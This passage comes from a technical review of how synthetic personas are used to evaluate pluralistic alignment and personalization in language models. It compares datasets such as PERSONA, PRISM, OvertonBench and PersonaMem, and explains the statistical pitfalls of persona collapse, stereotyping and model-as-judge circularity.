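An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. If someone asks whether their city should tax sugary drinks, the model might explain the health case for the tax and the objection that it hits poor families hardest. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. This approach suits advice, but it leads to false balance if the window is drawn badly.

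A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts whichever perspective someone asks for, such as that of a religion, a school of philosophy or a group. This is useful for customizing an assistant, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they refer to.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. If 70% of a city's residents support a tax, about 70% of the model's answers support it too. Researchers need this to simulate surveys, but it's hard to say which population a general chatbot should match.

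*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on pluralism and neighbouring topics. Of these, 29 specify both a pluralistic goal and a real group of people to measure against, and only four of those 29 address Overton pluralism.

### Which fault damages which claim?

For Overton pluralism, the wrong mix of people does little harm as long as nobody is missing. A set with half as many shopkeepers as it should have can still produce the shopkeepers' objections to the tax, and each view counts once however many personas hold it. Persona collapse does more harm because it can remove views entirely. If 10% of every group holds some view but every persona gives its group's most common answer, that view disappears even from a set that matches the census.

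*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared model-written reviews with human ones. It reports that persona prompts covered more of the human topics than raising the temperature did, with Gemini 2.5 reaching 98%. However, all the models covered far fewer of the reviewers' overall perspectives. Persona-prompted reviews can apparently cover nearly every topic people raise without combining those topics into the positions people hold.

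Caricature causes the opposite problem, because it adds views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair two measures:

coverage = views that both people and the model express / all views that people express

validity = views that both people and the model express / all views that the model expresses.

If people hold five views and personas produce six, of which four match, coverage is 80% (four of five) and validity is 67% (four of six). A benchmark that reports only coverage would reward a model for inventing more opinions.

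Steerable pluralism can survive an unrepresentative set, since a researcher can test each perspective separately, but exaggerated personas make it easy to mistake a stereotype for success. Wu and Bodhwani measure steering by how much closer it brings a model to its target:

improvement = distance from the target before steering − distance after steering.

Suppose a model's answers on the tax are evenly split by default, and 90% are in favour when it answers as a pensioner. If 95% of pensioner personas favour the tax, steering has moved the model 40 points closer to the personas, from 45 points away to 5. But if 60% of real pensioners favour it, steering has moved the model 20 points further from them, from 10 points away to 30.

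Distributional pluralism is the most vulnerable of the three because both faults change the share of each opinion. Weighting the personas can correct the mix of people, but it can't restore opinions that never appear in the model's output.

### How PERSONA tests pluralism

Castricato and colleagues built PERSONA so that researchers could test pluralistic alignment without recruiting new people each time. Its questions came from PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots. The team started with 8,011 opening messages, dropped those that had fewer than five words or no question mark, and had GPT-4 remove questions that seemed unlikely to divide people. This left 3,868 prompts, 3,000 for training and 868 for testing.

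Each persona received 150 of the training prompts and 50 of the test prompts, with one pair of answers per prompt. The team matched prompts to personas at random because a model might otherwise learn to guess a persona's opinions from the topic of the prompt. As a result, a persona can get a question it would never ask.

In every pair, the dataset labels the answer that GPT-4 rewrote for the persona as preferred to the generic one. Real people don't always prefer tailored answers. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people each compared first replies from four models without knowing which was which. They chose the ordinary model 22.0% of the time and a version whose prompt described them 17.7% of the time. They chose the tailored version less often largely because its answers were shorter, and the models were small, so GPT-4's rewrites might have done better. Still, a dataset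 that always labels the tailored answer as preferred can't include people who would rather have the generic one.

PERSONA's human check involved 80 participants and 20 personas. Four people played each persona and answered ten questions as that person would. The team then measured their agreement with the models using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

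Castricato and colleagues report that GPT-4's values were concentrated between 0.6 and 0.8. With two equally common answers, this means agreeing 80–90% of the time. (The paper also says that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, which sits oddly with its praise for GPT-4.)

But the participants were also pretending, and none of them had to resemble the persona. They were like the outsiders in Wang and colleagues' study, whose guesses about a group were often closer to the models' answers than the members' own answers were. High agreement may show that GPT-4 and the participants share an idea of what such a person is like, whether or not that idea is right.

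Some personas are also hard for people to play. In a pilot study for *EMPA* (2026), an empathy benchmark, annotators disagreed substantially because they struggled to adopt unfamiliar personas, such as elite climbers or people with rare diseases. *EMPA* concludes that accurate labels would require raters who match each persona.

In the resulting benchmark, PERSONA Bench, a model answers a question for a persona and a judge decides whether the answer needs revising to suit that persona. Models given no information about the persona passed about 5% of the time. Models did best when they first summarized the parts of the profile relevant to the question. These summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. The effect of step-by-step reasoning is unclear, because it lowered scores according to the paper's text but raised them according to the caption of the results chart.

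In another test, models had up to 16 tries per question, and Llama 3 70B beat every OpenAI model. This test is lenient, because a model with a 5% chance of passing each try would pass at least once on 56% of questions if the 16 tries were independent.

PERSONA Bench tests steering. Although its personas match the census on many attributes, it doesn't compare the distribution of a model's answers with that of Americans' answers. It also doesn't test Overton pluralism, and a model could score highly at the expense of that kind of pluralism. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with claims from natural crowd responses and reports that models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief.

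### GPT-4 at every step

GPT-4 filtered PERSONA's profiles, wrote their open-ended traits, wrote both answers in each pair, played the personas to check the labels and served as the benchmark's judge. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly predicts that a retired Catholic nurse would want her faith mentioned in advice about insomnia. The same error can make her devout in the profile, put prayer in the rewritten answer, and lead GPT-4 to choose that answer when it plays her. These steps would all agree, but no real person like the nurse would have checked them.

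Castricato and colleagues had a good reason for this design, since they wanted to evaluate models under the same preferences that generated the data. The circularity also doesn't seem to have favoured the judge's own model family, because GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were among the worst models in the test with 16 tries. The problem is that GPT-4's portrayal of each person determines what counts as a good answer.

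Using judges from other companies would help only partly. Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Mistral Large largely agreed with one another and with GPT-4 when they played the same personas. But that agreement may reflect shared stereotypes, because models from different companies often produce similar answers.

A small example shows how far off a perfect score can be. Suppose people split 70/30 on the sugary drinks tax and the personas split 95/5. These are the total variation distances for three models:

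| Model's answers | Distance from personas | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0 points | 25 points |
| 85/15 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 70/30 | 25 points | 0 points |

The personas rank the three models in exactly the wrong order. A developer who starts with the 70/30 model and trains it toward the personas will see the score improve at every step while the model gets further from the public's views.

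Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the model's distance from people must lie between

|distance from personas to people − distance from model to personas|

and the sum of the same two distances. If the personas are 25 points from people and the model is 5 points from the personas, the model is between 20 and 30 points from people. Without the first number, the benchmark score gives no useful limit on the error. The number can be large. In Jang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, described earlier, the personas were 46 points from the real survey results, so a model that matched them perfectly would also have been 46 points off.

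A model can match people's overall views perfectly and still be badly wrong about groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one with 80% support for an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two percentages gets the overall 50/50 split exactly right but is off by 60 points for each group.

### What human data adds

Several datasets record the judgments of real people:

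| Source | Whose judgments | Countries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA | 1,586 personas | 1 | 317,200 pairs |
| PRISM | 1,500 people | 75 | 68,371 rated answers |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | 5 | 233,319 comparisons |
| OvertonBench | 1,208 people | 1 | 28,992 ratings |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that people from around the world had with 21 models, and how they rated the answers. Participants also described themselves and how they wanted an AI to behave. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. But the full dataset has too many white, Western and educated people to represent the world, and everyone in it speaks English.

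Human raters can also be more varied than the answers they choose between. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday chatbot questions, some of which the team had picked to reflect different values. People within each country differed widely in how traditional or secular their choices were, and in whether they favoured self-expression or economic and physical security. When 21 models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and toward self-expression, and the range of those answers covered only 41% of people's positions.

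Too little variety among a model's answers limits what anyone can learn from a preference dataset. When a model answered the same question four separate times, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, so people who wanted one usually couldn't show it. Zhang and colleagues raised the figure to 60% by asking the model for four answers with diverse values in a single request. They used this method to build Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. PRISM has only one rater per prompt, and in PERSONA any disagreement comes from GPT-4.

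PERSONA addresses the same problem by rewriting answers. Castricato and colleagues chose this method partly because ordinary samples from leading models may be too alike. Rewriting widens the choice of answers, but the rewrites still depend on GPT-4's prediction of what a traditional person would want to read.

OvertonBench measures Overton pluralism with a US sample that matches the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had each person write their opinion on three questions, vote on other people's opinions and rate how well eight models' answers represented their own view. The team grouped people who voted alike. An answer counts as covering a group's view if the group's average rating of it is at least 4 out of 5.

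For example, people fell into six groups on gun control. A model that represented only the largest group, with 61% of participants, and a compromise group with 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the groups by size would raise the score to 0.66. The eight real models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 across 60 questions. The score was 0.69 when a view counted as covered if any of the eight represented it, so all eight missed some views.

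This benchmark can miss rare opinions too. Each question had about 60 participants, and a random sample of 60 people has a 55% chance of missing a view held by 1% of the population.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings. The models' scores based on these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with their scores based on the human ratings. This is also simulation, but Gemini's input included each participant's written opinion and their ratings of other answers to the same question. The result therefore supports using a model to extend real data more than it supports using one to invent people.

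### Do synthetic winners also win with people?

*PRISM-X* provides the most direct comparison between real people and simulations of them. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models: an ordinary Llama model, one trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, one trained to adapt to each person's ratings, and one with a description of the person in its prompt. GPT-4o then simulated 497 of the same people, using their demographics and how they had described their values.

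GPT-4o's overall ranking of the four models mostly matched the human ranking. When it held its own conversations with the models, it put them in the same order as people did. When it read the participants' real conversations instead, it swapped the top two, which people had rated almost equally. The models' estimated strengths correlated with the human estimates at 0.98 and 0.99, though a high correlation is easier to get with only four models.

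GPT-4o did much worse at predicting individuals. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 on average for random rankings, shows how much:

| Source of the ranking | τ with the person's ranking | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

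A τ of 0.11 means that about 56% of pairs are in the right order. Over 1,855 trials, even a weak signal can recover the average ranking, because errors in different directions cancel out. GPT-4o also had a strong bias toward whichever model came first in its prompt. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, which kept this bias from favouring any one model. A benchmark with a fixed order could easily rank the wrong model first.

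The simulated people also differed much less from one another. The team measured the distance in meaning between messages from different users. In every type of conversation, the human and simulated distributions of these distances hardly overlapped, with a maximum gap of more than 0.90 out of 1 between the cumulative distributions. Some of the gap may come from GPT-4o's uniform writing style, but the topics differed too. Only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration, while GPT-4o tended to raise subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. A test of pluralism that lets simulated users choose the topic could leave out many of the questions that divide people most.

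Training on synthetic preferences can also help real people. In *FSPO* (2025), Singh, Hsu and colleagues trained a small Llama model to infer a user's tastes from a few choices, using 1,500 synthetic users. With synthetic users, its answers beat the original model's 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when it first wrote a description of the user. With 50 real people, its answers won 68.2% of the time, so its advantage over the 50% expected by chance was roughly half as large as with synthetic users.

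Singh and colleagues did not design their synthetic users to reproduce human disagreement. When a profile didn't settle which answer its owner would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the profile to justify it. This reduced the average uncertainty in repeated choices from the equivalent of a 66/34 split to that of a 97/3 split. The team also regenerated data when users disagreed too much. These changes made the preferences easier to learn but made the dataset useless for estimating how divided people are. The researchers left out questions about values too, so their success with topics like travel advice may not extend to abortion or religion.

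Data about real people can also make better training material. Agarwal and colleagues, who built the PLURAL dataset from survey answers, used the same pipeline to make an alternative version for India from PersonaHub personas. The survey-based version aligned models better. However, they selected PersonaHub profiles that contained the string "india", which could also match profiles that mention Indiana. Better sampling might have narrowed the gap.

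### What a testbed can claim

A persona set can be a useful testbed even if it doesn't describe a real population. Researchers can assign known preferences to personas and check whether a training method recovers them. They can't do this as cleanly with people, whose true preferences are uncertain. They can also give 5% of personas an unusual preference and see whether the method ignores it. Such an experiment can show that one method preserves a minority's preferences better than another under those conditions, even if no real minority has those preferences.

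Zhang and colleagues used a similar argument to defend having GPT-4o both label preferences and judge the trained models. They were testing whether more varied answers make values easier to learn, so they kept the judge the same and changed only the answers. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the original models on the chosen value only slightly more often than chance, while those trained on varied samples won about 70–90% of the time. The judge's mistakes affect both conditions, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

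A method's failure in a testbed can be more informative than its success, because a method that can't learn large, consistent differences between personas will probably struggle with the smaller, messier differences between people. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should check that the personas do give different answers, since a method can't learn differences that persona collapse has removed.

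PERSONA supports the claim that one method fits GPT-4's portrayal of the 1,586 personas better than another. It can also show which parts of a profile a model uses. It doesn't show that a model represents Americans, serves some real group well or preserves the public's disagreement. Testing those claims requires asking the people concerned the same questions, with enough respondents in each group.

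A basic check of this kind needn't be expensive. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £16,000 for all 1,500, before recruitment fees. A random sample of 400 people would estimate a 70/30 split to within about 4.5 percentage points, which is more than precise enough to show that a persona set splitting 95/5 doesn't match the population.

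## What do they mean for personalization benchmarks?

Personalization benchmarks measure whether a model can infer facts about a user, remember them and use them when they matter. Each question concerns one person, but the score is an average over users, so it matters whether those users as a group resemble a real population. If their traits are easier to infer than real people's, the score will be too high.

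### Who the users are and who decides what is right

LaMP (2023) uses text written by real people. Its seven tasks include tagging movies and writing headlines. In the headline task, a model is given a journalist's earlier articles and asked to write a headline for a new one. The correct answer is the headline the journalist wrote, so nobody has to guess what the journalist would have wanted. But the tasks are narrow, and the journalist might have been just as happy with a different headline.

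PersonalLLM, from 2024, has no written personas at all. It simulates users with reward models, which are programs that predict how highly people would rate a reply. Each user is a different weighting of the same reward models, so user u's score for reply y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = Σ w_i × r_i(x, y), summed over the reward models i.

Suppose one reward model rewards brevity and another rewards detail. The first gives a short reply 8 points and a long reply 4, while the second gives them 2 and 7. A user who weights the two scores at 0.8 and 0.2 prefers the short reply, by 6.8 to 4.6. A user who weights them at 0.3 and 0.7 prefers the long one, by 6.1 to 3.8.

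According to *PersonaMem-v2*, this design is meant to simulate diverse preference profiles. With persona prompts, one model has to predict how different people would judge a reply, and this is where personas tend to collapse or turn into stereotypes. Changing the weights changes the preferences directly, without a demographic label. But nobody knows which real person, if any, has the preferences that a given set of weights produces. The reward models also limit the variety, because if they all score the longer of two replies higher, every simulated user will prefer it.

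PrefEval, from 2025, tests whether a model follows a user's preferences later in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It has about 3,000 constructed preferences on 20 topics. Users state some preferences and only imply others, for example by choosing among options. None of the preferences change over time.

PersonaMem is mainly about changing preferences. Jiang and colleagues based its 20 users on short PersonaHub descriptions, and GPT-4o wrote both the conversations and the life histories on which the right answers are based. *PersonaMem-v2* does much the same with 1,000 PersonaHub descriptions and GPT-5, but its users mostly reveal their preferences indirectly, for instance in an email they want polished.

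*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from real behaviour on social media. It uses a Meta dataset that pools the histories of groups of about ten people with similar interests and draws synthetic users from each pool. The 200 users chosen for the benchmark have over a million recorded reactions to posts. The raw data contain only hashtags, timestamps and reactions, so GPT-5.5 wrote the biographies, messages and chatbot conversations.

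| Benchmark | Source of the users | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| LaMP | Real people's text | What the person wrote or chose |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted reward models | A high score from that user's weights |
| PrefEval | Constructed preferences | Following the preference |
| PersonaMem | 20 PersonaHub descriptions and GPT-4o | The written life history |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 1,000 PersonaHub descriptions and GPT-5 | The written preference |
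| PersonaMem-v3 | Pooled social media logs and GPT-5.5 | Later behaviour for feed ranking, mostly written profiles and model judges elsewhere |

The best models of early 2025 scored about 52% on PersonaMem, where guessing gets 25%. Across 15 models, accuracy averaged 72% on questions about why a preference had changed, but about 36% on questions that required applying information about the user to a new situation. On PersonaMem-v2's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%. A small Qwen model scored 53.8% after training on separate questions from the same pipeline, and 55.2% with a trained memory. The Qwen model may have become better at understanding users, or at detecting how GPT-5 tends to hide a preference in an email. Testing it on real users' text would help show which.

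Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score on PersonaMem-v3 in August 2026, at 53.7%. The three versions of PersonaMem have different tasks, so the similar scores don't mean that models have stopped improving.

Feed ranking is the part of PersonaMem-v3 closest to LaMP. The model ranks 16 posts, and the correct one is a post the user later engaged with. Scores ranged from 25% to 35%. A random order would score about 18% if only that post counts, so the models improve on chance, but not by much. Even here the users aren't quite real. Two users from the same pool of ten probably have more similar histories than two real members of that pool would.

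The written profiles also leave out minor interests. An interest enters a profile as a long-term preference only after about 20 explicit reactions, such as likes, or 100 implicit ones, such as lingering on a post. This is a sensible guard against inventing preferences, but it makes a person's interests look simpler than they are.

### Stereotyped users are easier to predict

A model that ignores everything a user has said can score well on a benchmark that uses personas, even if it would score poorly with real people. In the opening section's two-group example, knowing someone's group removes 92% of the variance among personas but only 4% among people. Suppose a benchmark asks a model to predict a user's answer on that example's 5-point scale, and the model guesses from the group alone. In the higher-scoring group, guessing 4 is right for at least 91% of personas. Real people in that group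 average 3.2, so the best guess is 3, which is right about 38% of the time if their answers roughly follow a bell curve.

*PersonaMem-v2* shows that this happens in practice. It labels each preference as stereotypical, neutral or anti-stereotypical for the persona who holds it. Average accuracy across the models tested was 48.9% on stereotypical preferences, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on anti-stereotypical ones. The 16-point gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences is wider than the range of overall scores among the OpenAI models in the study (37–48%). A benchmark's mix of users could therefore affect the score more than the choice of model does.

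GPT-5 checked these labels by guessing a persona from a preference alone, so "stereotypical" reflects GPT-5's judgment, which might differ from people's.

To exclude easy guesses, PersonaMem dropped every question that a model could answer without any context. But during the test, models also receive the user's name, age, gender, race and occupation. If the filter withheld these details, it would have kept questions whose answers are easy to guess from "retired accountant, 73". Running the test with the demographic details but no conversations would show how much of the score comes from such guesses.

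### Simulated users say what real users leave out

Batzner and colleagues found that 38 of the 63 papers they examined (60%) used fully constructed interactions, often with the persona's traits stated outright. A model given the statement "I am a vegetarian" only has to recall it, whereas with a real user it may have to infer this from a shopping list that may be for someone else.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, measured how much harder it is for a model to extract facts about real users than about synthetic ones. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract lasting facts about 47 real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and about 30 synthetic users from three benchmarks, including PrefEval. Three annotators checked 1,983 of these facts against the conversations and found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the user was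 real.

More than half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralizations. For example, the model concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. In other cases, it treated details of the task as facts about the user, such as when it inferred from a fictional cover letter that a user had five years of marketing experience.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators agreed only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.31) and WildChat identifies users by internet address, so one "user" may be a whole household. But *PersonaMem-v2* supports the direction of the gap. When its conversations included other people's preferences, models told them apart from the user's own only 17.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% accuracy on the user's own preferences. Benchmarks that leave out other people's preferences will overstate how well a model would do with real chat logs.

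### Simulated users write alike

Real users also differ in how they type. In the PersonaFactory experiment described earlier, short PersonaHub-style profiles barely changed how messages sounded. Only 5.5% of rewrites took on the persona's style, compared with 3.1% with no persona and 69.2% with PersonaFactory's own format. Doan and colleagues also tried 83-word profiles in the format of SynthPAI, an earlier dataset of invented Reddit users. These profiles include a description of writing style, and 43.5% of rewrites took on the persona's style. The two formats did about equally well when they carried the same information at the same length, so the gap between them seems to come mostly from how much the profile says about typing.

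PersonaMem and its successor both expand PersonaHub descriptions before using them, and the successor adds conversational styles, so the 5.5% isn't an estimate for either benchmark. It does show that if a benchmark used the short descriptions unchanged, nearly all its users would write in the model's default voice. Their clear, uniform prose would probably make facts easier to extract and so raise scores. The benchmark also couldn't test whether a model notices that a user writes in a second language or wants short answers.

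Rewriting messages to add style can exaggerate it. PersonaFactory's rewrites contain greetings, slang and emoji more often than real messages do, and a trained classifier can still tell the two apart. Language models are poor judges of whether the style is realistic. When Doan and colleagues added typing styles to PersonaHub and Nemotron personas, one model judge preferred the rewritten messages to the real ones by 67.6% to 17.6%, mainly because the rewrites were more casual.

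Real users aren't always more varied than synthetic personas. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the extracted facts differed in meaning from user to user. The average difference was 0.656 for unfiltered WildChat users and 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706 for the three synthetic sets. Many WildChat users only ask about code. The real users scored higher than all three synthetic sets (0.737) after the team had filtered them and selected a diverse subset, so that comparison isn't fair.

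### Real and simulated judgments of the same systems

A benchmark that is too easy can still rank systems correctly, which is often all a developer needs. A few recent studies let us check this.

In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4o mostly recovered people's overall ranking of four models. But the most important comparison for personalization is between the two models trained on people's ratings, because only one of them adapted to each individual. People chose the adaptive model's first reply 31.8% of the time and the other's 28.5%, so adapting to the individual added about three percentage points. GPT-4o reversed the order of these two models in one of its two tests.

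The differences that survived may have been easy to detect. First replies averaged 355 characters for both of these models, 306 for the ordinary model, and 262 for the model with a description of the user in its prompt. A judge that only counted characters would have reproduced the human ranking, except that it would have tied the top two models. People and GPT-4o both preferred longer replies, to about the same degree.

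*AutoSim* (2026) tests simulated users on conversational search. Ranking 12 systems by these users' satisfaction gave an order similar to that of NIST, the US standards agency. Kendall's τ was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs were in the same order, though with so few systems the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. When two more systems were added, the simulated users ranked NIST's third-best system 10th of 14. A developer who relied on the simulation would have rejected a very good system. Some disagreement may be legitimate, because NIST's scores reflect how relevant the results were rather than how satisfied users felt.

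Zhang and colleagues had three human annotators and five models decide which facts about a user should affect the answer to a given prompt. Each annotator picked about 20% of the facts, while the models picked 40–60%. The models agreed with each other (average kappa 0.60) more than the people did (0.43), and much more than they agreed with the people (0.30). If a benchmark's builders check its answer key by having several models vote, the models' agreement could easily hide this shared error.

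The team then gave the models only the facts that people had considered relevant and asked for a personalized reply. Annotators rated 54.6% of these replies no better than a generic one. Even for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the personalized replies scored only slightly higher than the generic ones, and for two open models they scored lower. Every model judge gave higher ratings than the people did.

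The judges' ratings also correlated weakly with the human ones, at about 0.37 for the best judge. But the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.33, and the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers. The actual users might have liked the personalized replies more. The weak correlation is therefore less solid evidence against the judges than their inflated scores are.

Some of the inflation comes from replies that explicitly mention details from the user's profile, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Such phrases had almost no effect on people's judgments, but several open models rewarded them. Among the five models, those that used such phrases more often also tended to reward them more. Five models are too few to be sure of the pattern, but it suggests the choice of judge could change which system wins.

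An individual user's satisfaction seems hardest to predict. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied assistants that write personalized research reports. Four model judges were given a user's papers and activity, plus six examples, and predicted whether that user had liked a given output. They did no better than always giving the more common answer. To make the test hard, the study paired each disliked output with the liked output most similar in style.

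### Is replacing people only a change of panel?

Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, argues that persona scores don't need to match human scores at all. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as *Simulating Field Experiments for Method Testing*. A method that scores well in New York may score badly in Jakarta, and nobody concludes from this that one city's test is invalid. Kang asks when replacing people with personas is the same kind of change, and proves that it is exactly when two conditions hold:

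- **Aggregate-only observation.** The method under test sees only the final score, never individual responses or who gave them.
- **Method-blind evaluation.** The score depends only on what the developer submits, not on who made it or how.

Suppose a method submits systems w₁, w₂ and so on, and receives scores o₁, o₂ and so on. Under these conditions, the probability of the whole exchange is

Π π_t(w_t | earlier submissions and scores) × Q(o_t | w_t), multiplied over all rounds t.

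Here π_t is the method's rule for choosing its next submission, and Q is the distribution of scores for a given system. Replacing people with personas changes only Q.

Kang shows with a small example why the first condition matters. Two judges vote yes or no, and the benchmark reports only whether they disagree. In the first panel, each judge votes yes 10% of the time on system 0 and 40% on system 1; in the second, the figures are 90% and 60%. Both panels disagree 18% of the time on system 0 and 48% on system 1, so their scores look identical. If the votes leak, however, a method can submit system 0, then submit system 1 if the first judge voted yes and system 0 again otherwise. In that second round, the judges disagree 21% of the time in the first panel and 45% in the second, so the panels are no longer interchangeable.

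Personalization benchmarks can meet the first condition, but public ones usually don't. A system has to see a user's history to personalize, and that still meets the condition if the developer submits a finished system and gets back only one average score from hidden users. But the PersonaMem datasets are public, so developers can study each user and question and adjust their systems accordingly. A method that learns from each test user's reactions during the test also breaks the condition, because it needs individual responses.

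The second condition is easier to meet. A multiple-choice key treats every system alike, and a model judge can too if it is shown only the reply. The benchmark also has to randomize the order of the replies, because GPT-4o favored the first model in Kirk and colleagues' study.

Meeting both conditions still guarantees very little about real users. A panel that always prefers the longest reply meets them. So does a judge that rewards the phrase "Given your interest in machine learning", because Kang counts clues in the text as part of the submission. The theorem shows that a persona panel can be a consistent place to compare methods, but not that the winning method will also win with real users, just as a method that wins with users in Jakarta may lose with users in New York.

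Kang also asks how many personas a useful benchmark needs. If two systems' true average ratings differ by Δ and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the chance of ranking the two wrongly stays below δ with a panel of

L ≥ (4σ² / Δ²) × ln(1/δ).

Suppose the systems differ by 0.1 points and the panel comes from one group in the opening section's example. Keeping the risk of a wrong ranking below 5% takes about 1,200 human raters (σ = 1.0) but only 108 personas (σ = 0.3). Flattened personas therefore make a benchmark seem to need about one-eleventh as many raters, although their ratings may favor the wrong system.

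The formula also assumes independent raters, and asking thousands of questions about the same few users doesn't add any. If a model's true accuracy varied between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its average over PersonaMem's 20 users would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, however many questions each user asked. With PersonaMem-v3's 200 users, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, if the pooled histories count as independent. Testing systems on the same users makes comparisons between the systems more precise, but the top two in PersonaMem-v3 are only 0.3 points apart.

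## Can persona sets be made more representative and more varied?

Matching a persona set to how common each kind of person is can conflict with making sure it includes rare kinds. Suppose 1% of a meal service's customers can order only by landline. If a developer draws 25 personas at random in proportion to the real customers, there is a 78% chance that none will be a landline customer. Including one on purpose makes the group 4% of the set, four times its real share, though weights can correct that afterwards.

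### Matching a population

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, try to build a persona set that matches the distribution of human personalities. They started with public posts from Reddit, Twitter and blogs, and had Llama 3.3 clean the text and pick out posts about personal experience. They kept only authors with at least six of these posts, and Llama wrote a short profile of each author, citing evidence from the posts. A language model then scored the profiles for faults such as invented claims and missing traits, and the team discarded about 30%, leaving more than 160,000.

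The next step was to choose profiles whose answers resemble people's. A model answered a 50-question Big Five personality test as each persona, and the team compared the results with a million people's answers to the same test. Each persona received the weight

w_i = (density of human answers at x_i) / (density of persona answers at x_i).

Here x_i is the persona's full set of answers, and the density measures how common similar sets are. This is the earlier formula for reweighting demographic groups, applied to answers. The team kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights, which reduces the share of overrepresented types.

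A second stage uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two populations. The cost of matching persona i with person j is

C_ij = Σ ω_k × (x_ik − y_jk)², summed over the questions k,

where x and y are their answers and ω_k is the importance of question k. Every persona has to take an equal share of the people. Where there are too many similar personas, some must therefore match people who answered quite differently, which raises their cost. If c_i is a persona's average cost, its chance of selection is

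π_i = exp(−c_i / τ) / Σ exp(−c_m / τ), summed over all remaining personas m.

The setting τ controls how strongly a high cost counts against a persona. The team drew 5,000 personas this way and compared them with six public sets and with personas that models wrote from scratch. These are the errors relative to human answers:

| Persona set | Big Five test | Three other questionnaires | Correlations between traits |
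|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| AlignX (personalization data) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| PersonaHub | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Tülu 3 training personas | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| New pool, random sample | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| New pool, resampled | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

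The Big Five column averages results from three models. Compared with the best alternative for each model, the resampled set cut the error by 49.8% with Qwen2.5-72B (against GPT-4o's personas), 45.1% with Phi-4 (against AlignX) and 37.9% with Llama-3-70B (against Synthetic-Persona-Chat). A random sample from the same pool would already have cut the error by about 16% with Qwen, 39% with Phi-4 and 13% with Llama.

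The Big Five test makes the resampled set look better than it is, because the team used the same test to select the personas. On the three other questionnaires, resampling lowered the error by only about 5% compared with a random sample from the pool. That random sample was about 29% better than the best public set. Most of the improvement that carries over to new questions therefore seems to come from starting with real people's writing. The correlations between traits also remain far from human ones, with an average error of 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1.

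The million people used as the target came from 223 countries and regions, but they chose to take a personality test online, so they aren't a random sample of the world. Nemotron's US personas could match this target poorly and still represent Americans well.

Hu and colleagues can also adapt the set to a particular group by retrieving similar personas and having a model rewrite them. This cut the original pool's error by about two-thirds on a health survey of US teenagers, but by only 5–11% on the World Values Survey in three regions. Rewriting brings back invented detail. For example, the model turned a "young, likely Asian" user into Alex Wong, a 28-year-old graphic designer in Hong Kong who supports democratic reform.

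Newer calibrated sets are much larger. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million personas calibrated to real survey data and describes each household in 36 fields.

### Covering rare kinds of people

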